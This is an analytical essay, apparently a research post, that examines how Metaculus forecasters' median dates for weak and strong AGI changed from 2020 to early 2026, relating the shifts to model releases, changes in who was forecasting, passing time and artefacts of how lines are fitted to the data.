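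Calendar years also make the early part of the fall look larger than it was. A move from 2057 to 2040 takes a distant date and makes it somewhat less distant, while a move from 2040 to 2031 brings it within a decade. The strong question's time remaining went from about 35 years to just under 18 by the end of October, and then to about eight and a half. It therefore halved once before ChatGPT and once more afterwards. If forecasters had in mind a constant yearly chance of AGI, a median T years away corresponds to a yearly chance of

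1 − 2^(−1/T),

which gives about 2%, 4% and 8% for the three readings. On this measure only a third of the change came before ChatGPT. The weak question's yearly chance would have gone from about 3% to 11% to 22%, with around two fifths of the rise before ChatGPT. Real forecasts don't have a constant yearly chance, so these figures are only illustrations. They do show that "most of the fall came before ChatGPT" is true of the dates and may be false of the opinions behind them.

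### The releases of spring 2022

The weak median fell about ten years in the first three weeks of April 2022. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* called it the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and listed three AI milestones that coincided with it. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper argued that developers could train better language models with the same computing power. Google presented PaLM, a very large language model, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

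PaLM was relevant to the weak question because it was progress on language, which matters for the Turing test and the Winograd sentences. Chinchilla suggested that later models would improve faster than the growth in computing power alone implied. DALL-E 2 produced impressive images, but none of the four tests requires drawing. In the comments on Leong's post, Greg Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had taken PaLM as the equivalent of the GPT-4 they had been waiting for. That would explain a sudden move in the forecast better than the release of DALL-E 2 would.

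The blog's author, Scott Alexander, doubted that the three results justified the change. Forecasters had cut the expected wait from about 20 years to about 10, but he thought the past decade had seen four or five equally exciting developments. As another possible explanation, he pointed to LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a constant subject and which many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read. In early April Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on that risk, had written there that he expected AI to kill probably everyone, and fairly soon. The post contained little new about dates, but it alarmed readers, and Alexander worried about an "information cascade", in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it.

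The post and the papers appeared within days of each other, so the readings can't separate their effects. They do show that attention alone could move the date. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* noted that on 19 April the weak median moved from November 2032 at about 2 p.m. to 14 June 2032 at 4:42 p.m. No major model came out in those three hours. Alexander's post had appeared the day before, so some of his readers may have entered forecasts, but people responding late to the papers could have caused the same move.

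The evidence is better for a second release, Gato, which DeepMind announced on 12 May. Gato was a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky dated a second drop of about five years to that day, after a first in mid-April. The blog's readings show a net drop of only three years, from January 2032 on 21 April to January 2029 on 19 June, so either he was rounding up or the median had moved slightly later again by June.

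David Johnston, who forecast on the weak question, explained his revision in the discussion under Jotto999's essay. He had forecast 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, and he moved to 2026 after the news about Gato. His main doubt had been that developers might see no point in combining language and game playing in one system, not that AI would be unable to do the tasks. In that case, the announcement would come long after AI could do them. Gato combined language and game playing, so he dropped that doubt.

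Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the same discussion that Gato only combined components others had published over the previous few years, and that Metaculus should have moved earlier. He seems right about capabilities, but his objection doesn't affect Johnston's reason, because the weak question requires a unified system and Johnston had learned that a leading laboratory wanted to build one. Johnston is a single forecaster, and he added that he tends to defer somewhat to the community, but he names the model, both dates and the condition that changed his mind.

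Forecasts on a related Metaculus question suggest that the May move surprised people. The question was what date "top forecasters" would give on 1 July 2022 for the first AGI. When it closed on 26 April, after most of the April fall, the median of the 81 forecasts was May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The answer turned out to be June 2030, earlier than the lower quartile. Some of the 81 forecasts were probably old, which would exaggerate the surprise.

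### The dispute over when the fall began

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), posted on two forums in March 2023, drew attention to the new medians. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about the shape of the fall. Gabe M drew a straight line through the strong question's whole history, which showed a fall of 5.5 years per calendar year. The writer gwern saw an upside-down V, with a rise through 2021 and a sudden reversal around December. This puzzled him because he could recall no important result from that month, whereas a break in February 2022 or later would have fitted Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. Gabe M then fitted a line to the data from 2022 onwards and got a fall of 16 years per calendar year.

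Another commenter, dsj, pointed out that choosing a statistical model can amount to choosing the conclusion. The same points could be read as one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat line, or as a slow, noisy decline. dsj also thought the data were too noisy to place the break in a particular month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 were for later dates than some made in late 2021.

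A made-up series shows how much the line matters. Suppose the median is flat from the opening of the strong question in August 2020, falls by 17 years on a single day in early April 2022, and is flat again until late March 2023. The least-squares line through a drop of H years, at a fraction s of the way through a period of T years, has a slope of

−6s(1 − s)H/T.

The slope is a fall of about 9 years per year over the whole period and about 14 from January 2022, though both come from the same single drop. If the series also rises during 2021, as the real one did, the rise partly cancels the fall and makes the slope over the whole period even smaller. Gabe M's two figures, 5.5 and 16, are therefore possible without a steady decline.

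The upside-down V has a different problem. A line with one bend at date k has the form

a + bt + c·max(0, t − k),

and its two halves have to meet at k. Since it can't drop vertically, it imitates a cliff by starting down early. In the made-up series the best-fitting bend is in October 2021, six months before anything happens. If the series first climbs by as much as it later falls, the bend is in the second half of November. Gwern judged by eye and didn't fit a line, but a reader who looks for two straight edges in the plot will make much the same error. A break that seems to be in December 2021 is about what a cliff in April 2022 would produce.

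There is still some evidence that the medians turned before April. The weak median drifted later during 2021, reaching 2047 in October, but was about 2042 when the April fall started. Forecasters may really have changed their minds that winter. dsj suggested that the cause was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out intermediate steps and was then starting to attract notice. But five years is about as much as chance alone could produce with so few forecasters and such a distant median. Colbourn had also picked out 2047 as the peak of the 2021 rise, so some fall from it was likely anyway.

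The dated readings on the weak question support dsj's first description. The median fell ten years in three weeks and another three years by 19 June. It fell only 14 months over the following six months.

### ChatGPT

The reading closest to the release of ChatGPT is from 9 December 2022, nine days after it. The weak median was then 30 October 2027. On 31 October 2022 it had been in 2028 (Hadshar gives only the year), so it had moved between two and fourteen months earlier. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), the blog post that recorded the December reading, concluded that ChatGPT had moved the date "not by much". The median had been moving earlier by about two and a half days per day since June, and at that rate it would have moved roughly three weeks in those nine days without ChatGPT.

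Nine days was probably too short for a fair test. The weak question gained nearly 400 forecasters between April 2022 and spring 2023, a little more than one a day, and its median took at least 19 new forecasts to move substantially. Unless ChatGPT brought in new forecasters much faster than usual, or existing ones returned quickly, the December reading would have excluded most of the forecasters' reaction.

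Forecasters also had good reasons to react only slightly to ChatGPT. It was a version of GPT-3.5, a family of models that programmers could already use, trained further to hold a conversation. A forecaster who had tried those models learned little from ChatGPT about what they could do. An anonymous commenter on Leong's 2023 post described this argument but explained why it didn't apply to most people. The commenter wrote that news about AGI had sounded to outsiders much like the promotion of a cryptocurrency scam until they could use the models themselves. Only then could they tell a system that worked from one that, in the commenter's view, didn't, such as IBM's Watson.

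If that is right, ChatGPT influenced people who had distrusted the earlier reports, many of whom were not yet forecasting on Metaculus. It could also have changed experienced forecasters' predictions, even if they learned nothing new about the technology from it. They were predicting when a company would announce a system, and public demand for ChatGPT gave companies a reason to build the next one sooner.

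Forecasters outside Metaculus provide a rough comparison. Hadshar describes a tournament in which 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts gave forecasts until 31 October 2022. A survey between November and February then repeated its question on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability rose from 2.75% to 3%. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, though only ten answered the first time and 58 the second. ChatGPT evidently didn't persuade these groups that such fast growth was likely, but someone could easily have moved up their date for AI passing the four tests without changing their mind about growth.

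### GPT-4

Between 9 December and The Decoder's report, the weak median moved from October 2027 to January 2026, or about 21 months. At the pace of the previous half-year, it would have moved about nine months. That leaves roughly a year to be explained by GPT-4, the delayed effect of ChatGPT and all the other news of that winter combined. No dated reading is known from between 9 December and the release of GPT-4, so that year can't be reliably divided among them.

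The late part of the fall was much larger on the strong question, where the median moved eight or nine years earlier after the end of October. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, an undated forum post, gives a strong median of 2038, 11 years later than the weak median. That would put the weak median at 2027, which best fits the winter of 2022 to 2023. If the post dates from then, the strong median had moved only about two years by some point that winter, and most of the remaining six or seven years came later, closer to GPT-4. This inference relies on one rounded figure with a guessed date.

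Even the readings after GPT-4 are approximate. On 24 March, ten days after the release, Leong put the median for the weak question a little over two years away (roughly mid-2025) and the median for the strong question about ten years away (roughly 2033). The Decoder's dates are later for the weak question and earlier for the strong one.

OpenAI released GPT-4 with its results on a long list of school and professional exams, which many people took as a sign of general intelligence. Matuschak called it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks, but he noted that Metaculus's criteria for weak AGI were stricter. One forum user asked why anybody was still forecasting the weak AGI question, since Microsoft's researchers had already described "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied by listing the question's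 four conditions.

Exam results directly test only one of the question's four conditions, the SAT mathematics section, where the pass mark corresponded to a score of 600 in 2016. A high score alone would not have been enough, because the question also limits the SAT exams in a system's training data, and OpenAI didn't disclose what GPT-4 was trained on. Exam scores are indirect evidence of how a system would do on the Winograd sentences, and weaker evidence of whether judges would mistake it for a person. They are no evidence of whether it could learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen. GPT-4 therefore didn't plainly meet any of the conditions in the exact form the question required, even if its abilities made two of them look close to being met.

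Most forecasters seem to have thought that GPT-4 did not meet the question's conditions, since they left the median two or three years away. If most had thought it qualified, the median would have jumped to the present, because the question goes by the date when a qualifying system is first publicly described.

The fall in the strong question's median is harder to connect with GPT-4's exam results. Those results were relevant to the question's knowledge test and, less directly, to its programming test, but not to the assembly of a model car, which many forecasters presumably expected to come last. Yet the strong question's median fell more than the other question's. The gap between the two medians was about 15 years in spring 2022, 12 at the end of October, and less than six by the time of The Decoder's report.

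Some of the fall may have come from forecasters correcting an inconsistency. Christopher King, commenting on Leong's 2023 post, pointed to another Metaculus question, on the time between weak AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Its median was 42.6 months. If a superintelligence could also pass the strong question's tests, the strong date should have been less than four years after the weak one, but Leong's figures put it nearly eight years later. Medians of separate questions answered by different people needn't add up exactly, but a mismatch that large is hard to defend. A forecaster who noticed it could have moved the strong date years earlier without learning anything new about GPT-4.

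### New arrivals or changed minds

The number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 284 to 354 in the month before 12 April 2022, and The Decoder counted 747 a year later. If the 70 who joined in that first month had also made the 70 most recent forecasts, they would have held about 87% of the weight, enough to produce the whole April fall even if none of the original 284 had changed their minds. Some of those 284 also returned to forecast again, so the newcomers' share was smaller, but nobody has published how much smaller. Basil.halperin, who raised this problem under Leong's 2022 post, added that it wouldn't matter in a real-money market, where a price moved by new traders is as informative as one moved by existing traders who change their minds.

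In 2020 a burst of enthusiasm probably pulled the weak question's median to earlier dates, and it moved later again over the following year. Something similar happened to the strong question in 2022, when its median went from 2036 in July to 2043 in September. That question had a small crowd. Aldred (2023), in *[Our World in Data] AI timelines*, reports 315 Metaculus forecasters behind a forecast that was probably this one. With so few people, two readings could differ by four or five percentage points by chance. That could move the median by around four years if the curve was about as wide as the weak question's in early 2021. Chance could therefore explain more than half of the seven-year rebound, and the departure of a few enthusiasts could explain the rest.

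The median on the weak question didn't return to later dates. It stayed near 2029 in June and early July and then moved earlier, while the number of forecasters doubled. If the people who joined later had disagreed with those who arrived in April, they would have pushed the median later, as seems to have happened in 2021. The answer of June 2030 for "top forecasters" on 1 July is also evidence against attributing the fall to a brief influx of excited newcomers. That question opened before the strong one existed, so it probably refers to the weak one, whose ordinary median two days later was March 2029. If so, the date from forecasters with good records was only about 15 months later than the crowd's.

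Forecasts can still differ by decades depending on who takes part. The tournament that Hadshar describes asked when an "advanced AI" would arrive, using tests harder than the weak Metaculus question's and easier than the strong one's. On 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. All of these forecasters could have read about PaLM and Gato. If Metaculus had attracted more people like the tournament's superforecasters that year, its medians could have moved to later dates after the same releases.

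By spring 2023, the median came almost entirely from people who had joined since April 2022 or had returned to revise their forecasts. On a question with 747 forecasters, the oldest 354 forecasts together hold about 1/7,000 of the weight. Knowing who was new and who had revised wouldn't fully separate the effect of newcomers from that of revisions. Johnston, for example, revised because of Gato, but he also deferred to a community median that newcomers had helped to move.

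## Why did the medians settle after GPT-4, and did o1 and o3 move them?

For about a year and a half after GPT-4, no new model visibly brought either AGI date forward. The strong median stayed in late 2031 or 2032, and the weak median rose by more than two years. Both then fell over the winter of 2024 to 2025, the weak one by about 10 months and the strong one by about 21 months. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 and announced the next, o3, on 20 December. The timing fits o3 much better than o1, although an uncertain date on one copy of the weak question leaves some doubt.

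### The readings

Neither median has a dated reading between The Decoder's report in spring 2023 and September 2024. Google announced Gemini in December 2023, Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, all inside that gap. Comparing the medians before and after the gap can't separate any effects of the three models.

The weak median on Metaculus was 18 October 2025 when someone opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. This reading is undated but may come from the gap. It is close to the spring 2023 median, so either the market opened that spring or the median barely changed for some months before it began to move later.

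For autumn 2024, most readings come from the sidebars of other Metaculus questions, which list similar questions with their medians. The sidebar for Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* showed a median of 13 April 2028 for weak AGI, and the page's newest headlines, from 13 September, were about o1. This copy of the page comes from the site's "play" address, where data may lag behind the main site, so the median could be somewhat older than the headlines.

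Two more sidebars belong to questions about how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI. casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* is about superintelligent AI in general, and Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* is about an "oracle", which only answers questions. The newest headline on both pages is from 17 November. The copy of Anthony's weak AGI question with 1,523 forecasters has the same medians for the two intervals as these pages, 42.2 and 19.7 months, which helps to date it. The copy with 1,516 forecasters is probably only a week or two older, since the question had gained a little over one forecaster a day since spring 2023.

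| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Source (forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| About 13 September 2024 | 13 April 2028 | | Haifisch |
| Undated, probably autumn 2024 | | 29 November 2031 | Metaculus (1,421) |
| Early November 2024 | 12 November 2027 | | Anthony (1,516) |
| Mid-November 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Anthony (1,523) |
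| Soon after 17 November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | | casens |
| Soon after 17 November 2024 | 19 September 2027 | | Barnett |
| By 22 December 2024 | | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus (1,437) |
| 21 December 2024 or 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | | Anthony (1,554) |
| 30 December 2024 or 2 March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | | Anthony (1,581) |
| 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus (1,499) |

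### The effect of passing time

In the 17 months to September 2024, the weak median moved about 27 months further into the future. Passing time could account for the whole shift, although it looks like disappointment with the models of the period.

In the mid-November copy, the lower quartile was 13 months away, the median 35 months and the upper quartile 88 months. In spring 2023, the median was about 33 months away. If the spring 2023 curve had the same shape on a slightly smaller scale, about 30% of its probability would have fallen in the next 17 months. Once those months had passed without the event, the new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 65%. That date is about 30 months after the old median if the probability was spread evenly between quartiles, and somewhat less if the curve thinned out towards later dates, as it probably did.

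Enough people entered new forecasts for this drift to show up in the published median. The number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 747 to more than 1,500, and those who joined in 2024 had no reason to assign any probability to 2023.

For the strong question, the same arithmetic suggests that opinion improved while the date stood still. If forecasters in spring 2023 had put an eighth of their probability on the following 20 months, which is about what the curve in the December copy implies, their chance of arrival by October 2031 should have fallen from 50% to

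(50 − 12.5) / (100 − 12.5) ≈ 43%.

The figure was still about 49% in the December copy, so forecasters seem to have become about six points more optimistic over the period, just enough to cancel the drift. The gain is modest and the shape of the 2023 curve is a guess, but it makes the strong question's flat line poor evidence that forecasters ignored the new models.

### Gemini, Claude 3 and GPT-4o

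None of the three models was as clear an advance on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. They roughly matched the expectations of forecasters who thought other companies would catch up with OpenAI, and that OpenAI would make its own model faster and better at handling speech and images. In a forum exchange after the Gemini announcement, one participant said that people around them had a fairly measured reaction. The participant expected the next big update about the power of scaling to come from GPT-5, in one or two years.

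Another point from that exchange was that someone who sees a small chance of a breakthrough in any given period should expect to move their forecast slightly later most of the time and, occasionally, much earlier. The weak median moved much like this between 2023 and early 2025, creeping later for long stretches and then dropping.

The tests also gave forecasters little reason to react. Google reported that the largest Gemini model averaged 90% on MMLU, which meets one of the strong question's two thresholds on that test. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation and discuss images, both of which matter for the strong question's two-hour Turing test. But the strong question also requires a system to assemble a model car, and none of these advances help with that. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a charity that gives career advice, calls the strong question's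 definition overly stringent because robotics is lagging behind other areas of AI.

The equivalent obstacle on the weak question was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. One trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. The market stood at 29% in an undated copy. In November 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a similar 25% chance of weak AGI by 25 December 2025.

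Some people may have moved to later dates because they read the question's conditions. In the exchange about Gemini, one participant suggested testing models on an SAT exam written after their training data ended. The other replied that the question limits the SAT exams allowed in the training data. The first had not known this, and said it certainly changed their view of whether the event would happen soon. In 2020, reading the conditions closely probably moved people to earlier dates. But by late 2023 language models could do most of what the tests were meant to measure, and the detailed conditions had themselves become an obstacle.

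If forecasters had cared only about the last unsolved test, o1 and o3 should not have moved the medians, because neither model was a robot or had any obvious connection with Montezuma's Revenge. The remaining tests can explain why a routine release had little effect, but they can't have made forecasters indifferent to language models altogether.

A change in who was forecasting is harder to rule out. By November 2024, the weak median came almost entirely from people who had joined or returned since spring 2023. If they were less excited than the people GPT-4 had drawn in, the median date would have moved later without anyone changing their mind, as probably happened in 2021. The readings are consistent with this explanation but don't require it, since the passage of time is enough to account for the whole movement.

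### What was new in reasoning models

Earlier chatbots mostly began answering at once, but OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to work through a long chain of intermediate steps first. It used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that reached the right answer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes the improvement to both better reasoning and far more time to think about each question. At first outsiders could not easily tell how much each contributed. This mattered a great deal for forecasts because longer thinking costs money every time someone uses the model.

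The impressive results from o1 and o3 were in areas where answers can be checked. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. It reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. o3 also scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, according to OpenAI.

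Better programming is relevant to the strong question's APPS test, but the main reason to revise an AGI date was the hope that skill learned on checkable problems would carry over to messier tasks. Wiblin attributes this hope to people in the industry. It had a precedent, since training models to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything users asked for. A forecaster who shared the hope in January 2025, before it faded later that year, could reasonably have brought forward the date for every test, even the model car test.

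The o3 results could also affect forecasts by making investment more likely. In a forum discussion of o3, one participant argued that companies would now probably build training systems costing $100 billion to $200 billion. If AGI needed systems of that size and investors would otherwise have hesitated for years, this spending would bring AGI forward by those years, whatever o3 itself could do. Another participant said they had barely updated because they had already "priced it all in" after rumours about Q*, an OpenAI project that the press had reported on in November 2023.

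### The response to o1

Haifisch's page is a good baseline for o1 because forecasters had had at most about a day to respond to the model. Over the next two months, the weak median moved between six and seven months earlier, to 2 October 2027 on casens's page and 19 September 2027 on Barnett's.

The median moved by six months on a flat part of the curve, where a small change in probability shifts the date a lot. In the mid-November copy, each percentage point after the median covered about 65 days, so the movement was worth about three points, or perhaps four after adding the month or two by which passing time should have pushed the date later. On the same assumptions as for the noise in 2021, two separate draws of 1,500 forecasters would typically differ by about three points. Successive readings share many forecasters and should differ by less, so the movement may well be real, but it is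 too small to attribute to o1 with any confidence.

Press coverage that autumn gave forecasters little reason to expect AGI sooner. Both November pages included the Business Insider headline "Those bold AGI predictions are suddenly looking stretched". If the news from September to November was mixed, the forecasts may have moved further towards earlier dates after o1 and then partly moved back, leaving a small net change. There are no readings from late September or October to test this.

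The strong question has no reading from just before o1's release. In mid-November, two months after the release, its median was 31 July 2032, slightly later than it had been after GPT-4. The median was 29 November 2031 or later in every other reading from that autumn and early winter. Either o1 had no effect on the median or something else cancelled the effect.

The weak median moved little immediately after the release of o1, the best-known model of that autumn. It fell 11 months between the copies with 1,516 and 1,554 forecasters, but the earlier copy almost certainly dates from well after o1's release, so the fall began about six weeks after the release at the earliest.

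### The response to o3

It is unclear how much of the fall in the weak median came after o3, because the copy with 1,554 forecasters has two possible dates. A search index dates it 21 December 2024, but the page itself is dated 28 January 2025.

If 21 December is right, o3 is very unlikely to have caused the ten-month fall. OpenAI had announced it only the day before, and the median needed about 39 new forecasts to shift substantially. The fall would then have happened over the preceding month, and could reasonably be explained as a delayed response to o1, which OpenAI previewed in September and released in full on 5 December.

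The January date seems more likely, mainly because the strong question's median was still 1 January 2032 in the copy stored on 22 December. That copy could be older than its storage date, but probably not by much, because it shows the quartiles beside the median and the November copies don't. The two questions had usually moved together in response to news about language models, so a ten-month fall in the weak median before 21 December, with no change in the strong one, would be odd.

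The forecaster counts support the same conclusion. If the search index's dates are right, the weak question gained 27 forecasters in the nine days after 21 December but only 82 in the next six and a half months. With the later dates, newcomers arrived at a fairly even pace of 0.4 to 0.8 a day. This is weak evidence, since one would expect a burst of newcomers after a surprising announcement.

The change was far larger than the noise, whenever it happened. The chance forecasters gave weak AGI of arriving by 11 December 2026 rose from about 38% in mid-November to 50% in the copy with 1,554 forecasters. The chance of arrival by early October 2029 rose from about 61% to 75%. The upper quartile moved two and a half years earlier, from March 2032 to October 2029, while the lower quartile moved only three and a half months.

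Newcomers alone can't have caused this. The question gained 31 forecasters between the two copies, and the newest 31 forecasts have about a third of the total weight. If nobody else had returned, the newcomers would have had to be virtually certain that weak AGI would arrive by October 2029 to raise the combined chance from 61% to 75%. So some existing forecasters must have returned to revise their dates or reaffirm early ones. After that, the median moved only two months, to 14 October 2026 in the copy with 1,581 forecasters, which is no more than noise.

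The fall on the strong question is easier to date but harder to interpret. The median moved from 1 January 2032 in the December copy to 4 April 2030 in the copy stored on 22 February 2025. That is a shift of between five and ten points, depending on which of the two curves is used. The question gained 62 forecasters between the two copies, and the newest 62 forecasts hold about 55% of the weight. Newcomers who were only 10 to 18 points more optimistic than everyone else could therefore have produced the whole change. This is plausible because Metaculus had record sign-ups early that year.

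There was also much other news in those two months. Wiblin lists statements by the heads of three leading companies. Sam Altman wrote in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Forecasters learned from R1, as they could not have from o3, that OpenAI's method was neither secret nor especially expensive to copy. The medians don't show how much each event contributed, and the executives were probably reacting in part to the same reasoning models as the forecasters.

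Forecasters may also have been correcting the inconsistency that Christopher King pointed out in 2023. The median time from weak AGI to superintelligence on casens's question was still about 42 months. The gap between the weak and strong AGI dates was longer, at 69 months in spring 2023 and 57 months in mid-November 2024. By February 2025 the gap had shrunk to about 42 months, measured from the median of 14 October 2026. The match may be a coincidence, but once the weak date moved earlier, a forecaster who cared about consistency would have had to move the strong date too.

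The most direct comparison of opinions before and after o3 comes from a separate survey, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), which asked 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that forecasts made after the o3 announcement were generally more bullish. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, respondents expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance within the year.

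This is good evidence that o3 raised expectations about benchmarks, but the people who answered in January were not the same as those who answered in early December, and o3 may have drawn in enthusiasts. For some benchmarks the increase was also partly automatic, because nobody would forecast a year-end score below one that OpenAI had just announced. One respondent who had answered about a week before o3 later found that they had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, so o3 surprised them mainly about mathematics.

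### The level at the start of 2025

Sources differ by more than a year on the strong median at the turn of 2025. Wiblin gives July 2031 for "the start of 2025". 80,000 Hours, where he works, gives a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031 as of December 2024. But the February copy shows a median of 4 April 2030 and a lower quartile of October 2026, and a survey of AGI forecasts dated 4 February 2025 puts the median at about mid-2030.

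These figures are compatible if the median was falling quickly at the time. If it fell steadily from 1 January 2032 on 22 December to 4 April 2030 on 22 February, it moved about ten days earlier each day. It would then have reached July 2031 in the second week of January, which is near enough to the start of the year. By 4 February it would have reached early October 2030, a few months later than the survey's figure, so the fall was probably faster in January than in February. The December figure from 80,000 Hours matches the copies from before the fall, which have medians at the very end of 2031 and lower quartiles in mid-2027.

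The best estimate is therefore mid-2031 for the first days of January and spring or mid-2030 for February. Wiblin's July 2031 is a fair reading for the new year, but forecasters had by then only partly updated on o3 and the news that followed. Measuring the reversal later in 2025 from July 2031 instead of the February level makes it look about 15 months smaller.

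## Why did the medians move later during 2025?

The readings give little support to the common claim that GPT-5 caused the pessimism of late 2025. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, many users found it disappointing, and by the end of October both AGI dates were later than in the summer. But the strong median had already moved 27 months later between 22 February and 9 August, two days after the release, and it moved only another 16 months in the following half-year. The weak median was slightly earlier at the end of August than in mid-July, and the passage of time could explain its whole delay over the year.

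### The readings

| Question | Date of reading | Median | Time remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 years | Metaculus |
| Strong | 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 years | Metaculus |
| Strong | 25 October 2025 | May 2033 | 7.6 years | Metaculus |
| Strong | 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years | Anthony (sidebar) |
| Strong | By 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | about 7.9 years | Wiblin |
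| Weak | 21 December 2024 or 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 2.0 or 1.9 years | Anthony |
| Weak | 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 years | Anthony |
| Weak | 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 years | Anthony |
| Weak | 25 October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | 1.9 years | Metaculus |
| Weak | 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 years | Anthony |
| Weak | 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | 2.0 years | Metaculus |

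Wiblin gave the November 2033 date in an episode recorded on 29 January 2026. The median was still June 2033 on 30 October, so he must have seen the later date during those three months. The weak reading for 4 November is somewhat suspect, because a copy from early November 2024 shows almost the same median, 12 November 2027, and old copies of this page sometimes carry new dates. The reading for 30 October is securely dated and is only 24 days earlier.

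The strong median must have started moving later at some point in the five and a half months after 22 February 2025, but no dated reading of it is known for March to July. In February, forecasters were still moving their estimates earlier. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of prediction markets from 4 February, gives quartiles of 28 December 2026 and 27 March 2039, and by 22 February these had moved to 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038.

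The copy stored on 9 August could include a first reaction to GPT-5, but a two-year jump in two days would have required many returning forecasters to move their forecasts later at the same time. It took about 42 new forecasts to shift the median substantially, and the question had gained fewer than two forecasters a day since February. The copy's content may also be older than its storage date and predate the release.

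### Spring and early summer

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, five days after the February reading. Its gains were modest for its size, which gave forecasters a reason to doubt that larger models alone would bring AGI. There is no March reading to show whether the release moved the median.

The strong median moved later despite the other big event of the spring, the publication of *AI 2027* in April. In this story from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, AI takes over all AI research in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. Wiblin thinks the enormous coverage changed the mood. It may have pulled the medians earlier for a few weeks, but by August the strong median was more than two years later than before publication. According to Wiblin, even the people who wrote the story thought a superhuman programmer would arrive about a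 year and a half later than it does in the story.

The strong median may also have moved because different people were forecasting. The question gained 242 forecasters between 22 February and 9 August. If none of the earlier forecasters had returned, the newest 242 forecasts would have held about 95% of the weight, so the August median could almost entirely reflect the opinions of people who joined after 22 February. A burst of newcomers after o3 may have caused the optimism in February, and later arrivals may then have outweighed them, much as seems to have happened after GPT-3.

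Some people did change their minds, however, and did so before GPT-5 was released. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028. He credited an argument about the gap between benchmark performance and real work, and suspected that disappointing returns from larger models had made him receptive to it. In July, Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the group's forecasting model and "downlift", which presumably refers to a trial published that month in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

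### The share due to passing time

In February, the forecast for the strong question gave a 25% chance of AGI by 10 October 2026, which was 595 days away. If that probability was spread evenly over those days, 7 percentage points of it fell before 9 August, and AGI had not arrived by then. Ruling out that period alone would move the median to the date at which the February curve reached 53.5%. That is about 14 months after the old median, or half of the actual move.

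By the same calculation, passing time could explain five and a half of the 11 months by which the median moved between 9 August and 30 October. For the three months to the end of January, the calculation gives six months, slightly more than the five by which the median moved. In total, passing time could explain up to 25 of the 43 months.

This is probably too high. An even spread implies that in February forecasters gave the strong question about a 13% chance of being settled by the end of 2025. *Forecasting AGI* reports that traders on Manifold gave a similar 14% chance of AGI in 2025, but their market only required a system able to do any intellectual task, not one that could also build a model car. If forecasters on the strong question put half as much probability on the rest of 2025 as an even spread implies, the passage of time explains a little over a year of the delay. Changes of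 opinion and changes in the crowd would then account for the remaining one and a half to two and a half years.

The weak question needs no such explanation. The time remaining until its median date was about two years at both the start of 2025 and the end of October, and it never fell below a year and a half in between. A constant yearly chance of AGI would produce this pattern. Because the weak forecast put a lot of probability on the near future, the passage of time should have moved the median later even faster than that. In the copy with a median of 11 December 2026, a quarter of the probability lay before 10 September 2025, and most of that quarter had expired by 18 July. This was enough to move the median about 13 months later if the probability was spread evenly over the period, or about six months if forecasters had put only half as much on the months that had passed, but the median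 moved less than five months.

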